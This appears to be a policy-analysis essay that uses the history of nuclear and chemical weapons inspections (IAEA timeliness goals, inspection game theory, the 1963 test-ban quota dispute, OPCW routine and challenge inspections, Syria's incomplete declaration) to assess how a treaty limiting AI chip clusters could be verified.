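The IAEA bases its inspection timetable on how quickly a state could use diverted material. Geist defines detection time as the longest time allowed between a diversion and its discovery, and says it normally matches the estimated time needed to convert the material. The usual goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA may accept longer times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared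 material. Its current glossary reflects a greater emphasis on considering each "State as a whole" (IAEA, 2022).

For AI chips, the equivalent of conversion time is the time it takes to train a forbidden model. One pod of 128 H100s needs about three months to perform $10^{24}$ operations, so at least one of twelve random visits a year would probably fall within that time. If the owner removed the throttles from all 78 pods and joined them, the combined cluster could do the same work in little more than a day, and the chance of a visit during that time would be about 4%. Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take the whole site six or seven weeks, which raises the chance to a little under 80%.

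These figures assume that the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive. Owners usually get some warning, and even a short-notice challenge inspection gives them hours or days. If the owner can restore the hardware to its permitted state in that time, inspectors will not find the violation however often they visit. Frequent visits are therefore most useful for violations that are slow to reverse, and less useful for those that are quick to reverse, such as changes to cabling.

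For quick changes like these, inspectors have to rely on a camera, a meter on the pod's outside link or a tamper-evident seal. A broken seal stays broken after the owner has put everything back, so the chance of detection depends on how reliably the seal shows interference, which laboratories have tested, and not on how long the violation lasted. The frequency of visits only affects how soon inspectors learn of a violation. If they check the seals every three months, they learn of it about six weeks after it began on average, which may be too late to stop a training run but early enough to respond to one.

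### Inspection games

Owners who violate the restrictions choose where to put altered chips and when to start violations, and they take the inspection plan into account. Mathematicians began to treat this kind of problem as game theory in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for RAND, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the field has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

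A simple game with two periods and one inspection shows why the owner's choices matter. The owner may violate the rule once, gaining 1 if undetected and losing 1 if caught. If the inspector always inspects in the first period, the owner can wait and violate safely in the second. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The owner then gains one third on average, whether violating at once or waiting to see if the inspection is used. The inspector saves the inspection most of the time because it deters violations until it is used.

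To deter cheating, inspections must make it unprofitable on average, which in the simplest model means that the detection probability times the penalty must exceed the gain. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates this with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the right frequency of checks is the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly matched this rule, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them.

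Being caught under an arms agreement may also deprive the violator of the gain. Avenhaus therefore uses a payoff of $d$ for an undetected violation and a loss of $b$ for a detected one. A state with a detection probability $p$ will comply if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{d}{b+d}.$$

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the gain equals the penalty, and a 95% chance is enough if the gain is less than 19 times the penalty. For AI, the difficulty is the size of the gain, $d$. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the possibility that a large lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage as a reason to doubt that the leader would accept monitoring at all. If a government believed this, very few penalties would be large enough, and raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% might not change its decision.

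If a test wrongly flags 1% of compliant chips, a sample of 295 such chips will produce about three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Inspectors would have to retest whatever they flag before accusing anyone. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who expects everyone to comply gains nothing from checking and risks false alarms, and so is tempted to stop, which makes cheating attractive. The inspector can avoid this by committing publicly and credibly in advance to a particular test with a particular rate of false alarms. It can then be rational for the state to comply.

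Avenhaus also examines a site that gets one inspection at the end of the year, which is certain to find any violation. The violator's gain grows with the time until discovery. With no other visits, the penalty must exceed the gain from a full year of cheating to deter it. Adding one perfect visit during the year halves the required penalty if the owner sees the visit. If the owner cannot see it, or must commit beforehand to a date to start cheating, the penalty needs to be about 37% of the year's gain. The owner will always notice a visit by people, but a remote sensor could come closer to the unobserved case.

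According to *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, inspectors monitoring two parties should divide their effort between them when extra effort brings diminishing returns, as it usually does in sampling. When extra effort brings increasing returns, they should concentrate it on one party chosen at random.

### Seven inspections or three

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but the talks stalled over the number of inspections per year. Underground tests produce seismic waves, which monitors at the time could not always distinguish from those of earthquakes. An inspection meant sending a team to the site of an unexplained tremor to look for radioactive debris, by drilling if necessary.

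In 1960 the United States proposed a quota that it thought would mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet side later offered three, withdrew the offer, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By then the Americans had come down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev had understood that an American negotiator was ready to accept two to four, but Kennedy (1963) denied this in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Early in 1963 the United States moved to seven, and the two sides got no closer.

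*Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (F.A.S. Newsletter, 1963) reports that about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year, and that 75 of them would remain unidentified without extra stations. If one secret test were hidden among 75 unexplained tremors, seven inspections chosen at random would include it about 9% of the time, and three would include it 4% of the time. For a series of ten tests, the chances of inspecting at least one would be about 60% with seven inspections and a little over 30% with three. Officials expected to improve on random choice by using intelligence and the location of each tremor, but seven inspections were still a weak obstacle to a single test, though a serious one to a test programme.

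Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pointed out that choosing the right tremor was only one of four steps. Monitors also had to detect the event in the first place, draw the search area around the right place and find the evidence there. Colonel W. Y. Smith gave the result of multiplying the four probabilities in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*. The chance of discovering a violation was 1 in 100 with five inspections a year and fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections and fairly liberal assumptions. Smith thought an unpoliced moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, would be better than a badly inspected ban that made people complacent.

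The third step had already gone wrong in practice. In 1961 the United States detonated a nuclear device in New Mexico at a depth of about 350 metres. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 km, deep enough to count as an earthquake, and the site lay outside the area that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet criteria. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that results like these led many people to lose confidence in seismic monitoring.

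The Americans therefore wanted to settle what an inspection was before agreeing on how many there would be. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the talks had no satisfactory answer to "the number of what?" In March the US delegation set out the terms for its seven inspections, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963). A team of 20 to 28 people, including 14 American and British experts, would search up to 500 square kilometres from the air and on the ground. The host could exclude sensitive defence sites, but the other side could then cancel the inspection without using up any of its quota. Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the number first. They regarded two or three inspections as a political concession, since they believed that national seismic stations were sufficient. They also said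 that technical discussions had blocked agreement for almost five years.

The American negotiator William Foster admitted that there was probably no exact formula connecting the number of unidentified tremors with the inspection quota, and that setting it involved political judgement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* also records his point that, with a quota of three inspections, the United States would have to keep one until almost the end of the year, leaving two for the earlier months.

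In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a way around this. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, which had few military secrets. Wiesner suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole country, with at most four a year, plus 10 for the Kuriles alone, with at most three a year. The Soviet Union could say it had kept to its average of three a year, while the Americans could make up to seven inspections in a suspicious year.

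The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. The dispute over the number of inspections was only part of the reason the treaty left them out. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have supported a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a quota.

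Agreement on a number of inspections would have fixed how much risk a government took by running a series of tests, and it would have established that foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. Daley describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Neither figure could make up for a team that searched the wrong place, or show how many tremors would need explaining. American estimates of the number of such tremors were far too high. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero, so inspectors making even three visits a year would have had almost nothing of that size to investigate.

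## Declarations and routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has led to several thousand inspections at ordinary chemical plants, so it offers the fullest record of routine inspection in a large commercial industry. The treaty has 193 member states. Its inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

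### A ban on purposes, with lists of chemicals

Under the Convention, a toxic chemical or a precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The core of the treaty is therefore a restriction on use, and the same substance can be legal in one setting and banned in another. Police may use the tear gas CS on rioters, for example, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. OPCW teams visited Ukraine three times at its request and confirmed CS in battlefield samples.

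A definition like this also covers new and unlisted substances. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

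The convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, which inspectors cannot see and plant managers cannot look up. The drafters therefore added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a catch-all category for the rest of large-scale organic chemistry. The lists determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit, but not whether a chemical is a weapon.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that makes a site liable to inspection | Notice | Time on site | Inspections in 2025 |
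|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little use except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Above 100 grams in most cases | 24 hours, or 72 before a first visit | No fixed limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | 10 |
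| Other chemical production facilities | Most other synthetic organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours | 130 |

The plants in the last row make none of the listed chemicals, or not in significant amounts. The treaty covers them because many could switch to making toxic agents with their existing equipment and staff. Nearly two thirds of inspections therefore go to sites inspected for what they could make, although the treaty's prohibitions depend on purpose.

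The Convention's rule on former weapons factories is its closest equivalent to a capability restriction. A government may convert a factory to peaceful work, but the converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any comparable civilian plant. Inspectors keep checking this for years. In the winter of 2025–26, the Secretariat inspected two converted plants, one in Russia and one in Iraq, under rules for sites converted more than ten years earlier. There are few such plants and their specialised equipment is gone, so they are easier to verify than 100,000 working chips would be.

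### From declaration to report

The process leading to a routine inspection usually starts a year or more before the visit, when a company that exceeds a threshold reports to its government. The government combines these reports into an annual declaration and sends it to the OPCW. For a Schedule 2 plant, the declaration lists the chemicals and their amounts. For a plant in the catch-all category, it gives the general type of work at the site and a broad production range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, without naming products.

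A government can declare only what its companies tell it, and companies report more reliably if the law requires them to. In its annual note on counter-terrorism, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 member states with laws covering all the basic obligations, almost three decades after the convention took effect. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 26 had either passed none or not reported any.

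The Secretariat then selects Schedule 2 plants for inspection largely by the risk they pose. For Schedule 3 and the catch-all category, software draws sites at random, weighted by geography and plant characteristics. In these two categories combined, a country need not accept more than three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, so if it has 1,000, inspectors can visit at most 2% of them in a year.

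The host government receives one to five days' notice of an inspection, depending on the category of plant. When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the safety rules and the work done there. The inspectors then settle their plan and tour the site. At a Schedule 2 plant, they can expect to see the storage tanks, reactors, connecting pipework, control room and waste treatment. They check whether the equipment fits the declared activity. A reactor lined with a costly corrosion-resistant alloy, for instance, needs an explanation if the declared product isn't corrosive. At plants in the catch-all category, managed access gives the host more freedom to keep commercially sensitive areas out of sight.

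Inspectors then compare production logs, stock accounts and shipping papers with the declaration to see whether any chemicals are missing. They have a right to these records at Schedule 2 plants, but at Schedule 3 and catch-all plants they get access only if they and the inspected state agree that it would help the inspection.

Inspectors may also take samples, but do so at only a small minority of sites. A plant employee draws the sample while the inspectors watch. The team analyses it on site with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the mixture and identifies each compound by the pattern of its fragments. The instrument's software can compare those patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and display only the matches, so that the inspectors learn whether a listed chemical is present but nothing else about the company's recipe. If the host disputes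 the result, a laboratory elsewhere can repeat the analysis.

The inspection team gives the host government a written summary of its preliminary findings within a day of finishing. It completes its final report within ten days of the inspection, and the host can add comments. The report and any comments go to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unexplained, the Secretariat asks the government to clarify it.

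### Two hundred inspections a year

The Secretariat carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, meeting its target. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states might make the 2026 plan unfeasible.

About 5,000 sites have been liable to inspection in recent years, and inspectors visit roughly 4% of them annually. The share is much higher for Schedule 2, which has only a few hundred inspectable plants. It is about 3% for the catch-all category, where a typical plant can expect an inspection about once every 30 years.

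Routine industry inspections mostly find clerical errors, such as a company reporting its output in the wrong range, filing a chemical under the wrong heading, or being listed despite falling below the threshold. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. The full reports are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the visits are. The statistics alone can't show whether this record reflects widespread compliance or visits that are too rare or too brief to find anything.

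Random visits to 4% of sites a year have a 4% chance of including any one offender. About 74 sites would have to be cheating at once for a 95% chance of visiting at least one of them in a year, and a visit could still miss the evidence. By the earlier calculation, catching a three-month hardware violation would take twelve random visits a year to each site, with about 295 chip checks per visit. At that rate, the OPCW's 200 annual inspections would cover 16 data centres. A treaty covering 100 data centres would need 1,200 visits and 354,000 checks a year, which would take about 354 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector.

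The OPCW's inspection frequency is not a model for a hardware ban unless cameras and seals provide most of the monitoring between visits. But frequency alone slightly understates the value of the OPCW's routine inspections. A government that wanted chemical weapons would be unlikely to make them at a declared commercial plant that foreign inspectors might visit at five days' notice. Routine inspections therefore push cheating towards undeclared sites, which can never be randomly selected for a visit.

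During the Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025, a strike hit a chemical facility in Karaj, next to a site Iran had declared. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the Secretariat had no mandate to inspect the facility or monitor data about it, because Iran had not declared it. Iran may well have had no reason to declare it, but the Secretariat could only write to the Iranian delegation to ask about the damage, and two weeks later it was still waiting for an answer.

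### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped ship the chemicals out in 2014 and destroyed them, and the Secretariat later verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. Verification of the declared items worked almost perfectly, even during a civil war.

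The Secretariat concluded that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and in 2014 set up a special team to clear up the gaps and contradictions. Over the following decade the team listed 26 outstanding issues, seven of which were resolved. Some of the 26 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Meanwhile, OPCW investigators attributed several chemical attacks to the Syrian armed forces, including one in 2016 in which a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita.

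Other member states had few ways to make Syria correct its declaration, and none of them requested a challenge inspection. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, which had no visible effect on the declaration.

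The Secretariat could not freely visit the sites it suspected until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In a July 2025 statement, OPCW's *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the Director-General described 11 years of obstruction by that government and said it had continuously tried, without success, to mislead the Secretariat about the extent of the programme. But the deception partly succeeded. Although the inspectors knew the declaration was wrong, they did not know where the missing weapons were.

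The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from late May, states that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the Secretariat had information suggesting more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. The Secretariat's teams had visited nine sites by June 2025 (four declared and five suspected), 20 by March 2026, and somewhat more by late May. At that pace, first visits to the remaining sites would take another five or six years.

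Although Syria's new government cooperates, it still took more than a year to find the first munitions. At one site, inspectors dug into decayed, buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Further samples contained a second agent. At another site, samples showed indicators of nerve agents. Much of the progress came from documents. The teams gathered about 6,000 themselves, and in January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages. Inspectors also interviewed chemical weapons experts from the Assad years.

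In one of those interviews, in August 2025, the experts told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have qualified as chemical weapons. The Secretariat and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the Secretariat asked Syria to leave the cylinders where they were. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the inspectors then saw parts that might have come from them. Syria opened an investigation. There may be an innocent explanation, but the cylinders disappeared during the five months between the tip and the visit.

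In March 2026 the team had to leave Syria because of war in the region. It returned in the spring, and in May it found dozens of undeclared munitions at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of documents. The munitions included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June, Syria declared more production and storage facilities and a chemical used to make nerve agents, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in remarks reported by Rudaw. The OPCW restored the country's voting rights in July.

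In August the Secretariat verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the conference of member states on 24 November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She added that a team had found what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons earlier that month. The day before, a Syrian minister had told the conference that the country had destroyed its first chemical missile under OPCW supervision (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, which has an interest in reporting success.

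ThePrint quotes Nakamitsu saying the August mission was to verify the destruction of unfilled munitions and similar equipment, so the more worrying part of the old list, the large quantities of agent that may be missing, is still mostly unresolved. In May, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible, partly because Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search.

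Even a false declaration can be useful. Syria's gave inspectors specific claims to contradict, and the 26 numbered discrepancies were a better basis for sanctions and for the later search than a general suspicion would have been. But routine inspections of every declared site would have found none of the 42 bombs, which were discovered only after a change of government.

### What carries over to AI hardware

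A hardware treaty could copy much of the convention's administrative system. Thresholds that companies can apply themselves, annual declarations through a national authority, and site selection based on both risk and chance would all work for data centres. The rule that a host employee handles the equipment while inspectors watch would work too. Counting chips would be easier than accounting for chemicals, because chemical plants lose some material in every batch and inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy is normal. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors who found 9,970 of 9,984 declared chips in the racks would know that 14 were missing.

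Checking declarations against records should also work for AI chips. The Syrian documents and interviews helped because a weapons programme involves many people who write things down. A chip has a manufacturer, a buyer and usually several companies in between, and each has an account of the sale that inspectors could compare with the owner's declaration. This check would be considerably weaker if the owner bought from a domestic supplier controlled by its own government.

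The blinded instrument is the most attractive idea to borrow. A bandwidth tester that reports only "within the cap" or "over the cap" would protect secrets much as the mass spectrometer's filtered display does, but both sides would have to trust the tester's software. The chemical version has an advantage because any competent laboratory can repeat the analysis on part of the same sample with its own equipment.

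Chemical identification is the main part of the chemical weapons model that does not carry over to chips. Sarin has the same molecular structure everywhere, and a tiny amount is enough to identify it. Chemicals also leave lasting traces. Although the barrels in Syria had decayed in the ground, inspectors could still identify what they had held, partly from its breakdown products. A chip limited by a software setting has no comparable physical signature. Its silicon, weight and appearance under a microscope are the same in the permitted and forbidden states, and once the owner restores the setting, there may be no trace of the change. A chip built without the relevant circuit is closer to the chemical case because the circuit is physically missing, although checking for it may destroy the chip.

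With a dual-use chemical, inspectors can quickly identify the substance but must then work out its purpose from stocks, equipment and explanations. Under a hardware capability restriction, they don't need to establish a chip's purpose. Whether this makes verification easier overall depends on how reliably a test can tell a restricted chip from an unrestricted one. The OPCW has never faced that problem with chemicals, because it could identify them by mass spectrometry from the start.

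## The design and record of challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any member can request at any place under another member's control. These inspections were one of the issues that held up the negotiations in the 1980s (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, 2017). No government is publicly known to have requested one in the 29 years since the Convention took effect. The evidence on how they work therefore consists of the treaty's text, practice exercises, and cases where a government had grounds for a request but did something else.

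### From request to report

The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. It includes the country, the team's point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, with the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither side in the dispute may vote. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, calls this voting rule a "red light" formula in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

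Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rest of the timetable. Declared sites have a shorter timetable than undeclared ones, except for plants in the catch-all category of ordinary organic chemistry, which follow the longer one.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared site |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns which site it is | At least 12 hours before the team lands | At least 12 hours before the team lands |
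| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | Within 12 hours of landing | Within 12 hours of landing |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Within 36 hours of landing | Within 24 hours of landing |
| Team gets inside | Within 108 hours of landing | Within about 27 hours of landing |
| Notice to access, with the minimum notice | Up to 120 hours | Up to about 39 hours |

Most of the difference comes from negotiating the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line at least ten metres outside any building it wants to include. If the host rejects the line, it has 24 hours to propose another, which must contain the whole of the first. The team then travels to the host's line and can negotiate for up to 72 more hours. If the two sides still disagree, the host's line becomes final.

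Meanwhile, the host monitors the exits with traffic logs, photographs or video until the inspectors reach the perimeter and take over. Asada points out that monitoring by the host is useless if the host has something to hide. Even after the handover, inspectors are allowed to search departing lorries but not people or their private cars.

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. It sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The Council reviews the final report and must "address" any concern about a violation. The wording is vague because the United States opposed letting the Council or the full membership rule on whether a violation had occurred.

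### Practice runs

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through a hypothetical challenge inspection, which Tucker (2002) describes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making nerve agent at a 700-acre industrial complex, and the OPCW sends 30 inspectors. The airlines have few seats left, so the team travels on four flights, and the host country insists on waiting for the last one. The inspectors enter the complex 121 hours after the host learned which site they would inspect.

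By then the host has sent all the workers home, and keys to several buildings are hard to find. The inspectors may enter five of the 15 rooms in the research laboratory, chosen by number, and they find all five empty. The host refuses to let them sample some waste drums and offers waste water instead. The rules allow most of what happens in this inspection, which ends with no listed chemical detected, several ambiguities unresolved and the host demanding compensation.

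At least eight countries had held trial inspections by then, among them Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with teams of about ten. British officials concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what people told them. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out during a shift change, so the team concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. Tucker's account covers logistics and negotiation but gives no figure for how often a team found a staged violation. Planners would need that figure most, and exercises could produce it cheaply.

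### Managed access in a data centre

The inspectors have a right to enter the perimeter, but managed access can limit what they see inside. The host may remove papers, cover equipment (Part X mentions computers specifically), log off computer systems, limit chemical analysis to the treaty's lists, or ask the team to pick a sample of rooms at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover.

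These rules would suit a bandwidth cap fairly well. A data centre could blank its screens and cover the operators' desks without affecting the inspection. It could probably also cover the servers, since the cap limits only traffic that crosses the edge of a pod. But every point where a cable could leave the pod would have to stay visible.

The inspectors could not answer their question if the host covered the cables that leave the pod, or the throttle, switch and meter at its edge. If a cable runs into another customer's room, the inspectors need to enter that room too, or at least see where the cable ends.

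Two of the permitted measures would cause problems in AI inspections. The first is logging off computers, which matters little to a chemical inspector, but an inspector who wants to time a throttle needs it running. An AI treaty would have to guarantee a live test, perhaps with traffic that the inspectors generate themselves. The second is random selection. If a site had 78 pods, only one of them altered, and the host opened a third of them, as the fictional host did with its laboratory rooms, the inspectors would have a one in three chance of seeing the altered pod. Tucker's experts thought random selection worked best for rows of identical buildings with the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Pods fit that description, but a cheat who needs only one or two of them could leave the rest unaltered.

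The experts also disliked the most restricted form of "blinded" chemical analysis, in which the instrument gives only a yes or no. The analyst cannot tell whether a match was exact or partial, or even whether the instrument is working properly. The experts preferred to do the full analysis in front of the host. A blinded bandwidth tester would have the same weakness, though inspectors could offset it by first running the tester on a link they knew exceeded the speed limit.

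Managed access would be much harder for a limit inside the chip, because inspectors would need to examine the part that the chip's designer most wants to cover.

### Whether the violation would still be there

The timetable was a compromise, but it may be tolerable for chemicals. Asada cites arms control specialists who thought that equipment could still detect traces of an agent in the vessel where it was made, even after five days of cleaning. Traces of mustard gas and sarin can last far longer. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that a forensic team found both in a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it, but that chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little.

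Unrecorded changes to cabling are more like chlorine. If the owner of the site with 78 pods had removed every throttle to join the pods together, the time needed to put them back would depend on the site. At one technician-hour per pod, four technicians would finish in about 20 hours. At two, they would need 39 hours, which is the most a declared site would have. An undeclared site would have up to 120. Watching the exits would not help, because nothing has to leave the building. Without seals, meters or cameras, the inspectors would find a compliant data centre and no sign that the throttles had been removed.

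The request would still interrupt joint training, which would have to stop from the notice until the inspectors left, about five days at a declared site and eight and a half at an undeclared one. That is up to a tenth of a three-month run. The United Kingdom has argued that challenge inspections are useful partly because they disrupt and delay illegal programmes and make them harder to hide. A country that could spare a week would probably accept this, though not every month.

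Delay matters less when the violation is a large undeclared data centre, because nobody can remove the building, its power supply and its cooling in five days. A challenge inspection is therefore much better suited to checking whether a suspicious building is a data centre than to checking how a declared one was wired last week.

### Laws that narrow access

The Convention gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but it requires access only as far as the host's constitution allows, particularly its rules on property rights and searches. In the United States, if a site's owner objects, the government must obtain a criminal warrant stating where the inspectors want to go and why. It needs a separate warrant for each owner who objects, which could be slow at a data centre where one company owns the building, another the network and several others the chips. Japanese law fines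 anyone who refuses, but the fine does not give the inspectors access.

The 1998 U.S. law implementing the Convention went further, allowing the President to deny any inspection that may threaten national security. Asada concludes that a president who used this power would violate the treaty. An AI agreement would face the same tendency to refuse inspections, since the United States and China both treat advanced chips as a national security matter.

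Another difficulty is that a member with a facility in a country outside the treaty must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but still complies if it tries and fails. The drafters had military bases in mind. For AI hardware the gap could be much larger, because Chinese companies already rent chips in overseas data centres and American companies own data centres around the world. If only the United States and China joined a treaty, inspectors would depend on other countries' cooperation to inspect data centres there.

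### Accusations without requests

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons and of holding several thousand tonnes of agent. It repeated the accusation in 2003, at the first conference to review the treaty, and said that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself. The United States never requested a challenge inspection, although a senior American official had told a disarmament conference in 2002 that such inspections were indispensable.

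Cuba made its own accusation against the United States, about the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but it did not request an inspection either. If it had, the United States would have had to admit the inspectors, and Cuba would have had to help them because the base is on its territory.

Syria is the hardest case to explain. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre. OPCW teams had inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and found nothing inconsistent with the treaty. The Executive Council had ordered these inspections in 2016, and they were not challenge inspections. Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first one.

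Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to aim the missiles had enough to define the perimeter of an inspection site. Greengarden also counts at least twelve Council members that would have backed a request, one more than needed to keep the Council from blocking it. The claim about the Council seems right, but it is less clear that an inspection would have worked. Syria might have refused access, and chlorine, the gas used in most of the attacks, is a legal industrial chemical that a pharmaceutical laboratory has reason to keep.

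Governments responded to the Novichok poisonings through procedures other than challenge inspection. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to send experts, who confirmed what the poison was. Germany asked for similar help after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020. In October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, which gives a government ten days to reply. Russia denied responsibility and answered with questions of its own. Britain and Germany had the victims and samples on their own territory, but to request a challenge inspection in Russia, they would have had to name a site there.

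### Why governments hold back

The fear of finding nothing applies to all these cases. Asada expects the public to treat a clean inspection as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the accuser to act afterwards. A clean inspection is much weaker evidence than that. Suppose a government is 80% sure that another is cheating, and that an inspection of a guilty site would find proof 30% of the time. A clean result should lower the government's confidence only to about 74%. If the owner can undo the violation before the inspectors arrive, the chance of finding proof is perhaps 5%, and a clean result should lower the government's confidence only to about 79%. The accused could still announce that inspectors had cleared it.

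Tucker's experts said more bluntly that a government storing filled shells in a building would refuse inspectors entry, because getting caught would be worse than obstructing them. They advised the accuser to say from the start that the inspection was meant to clarify a concern, and to expect at most "a whiff of cordite".

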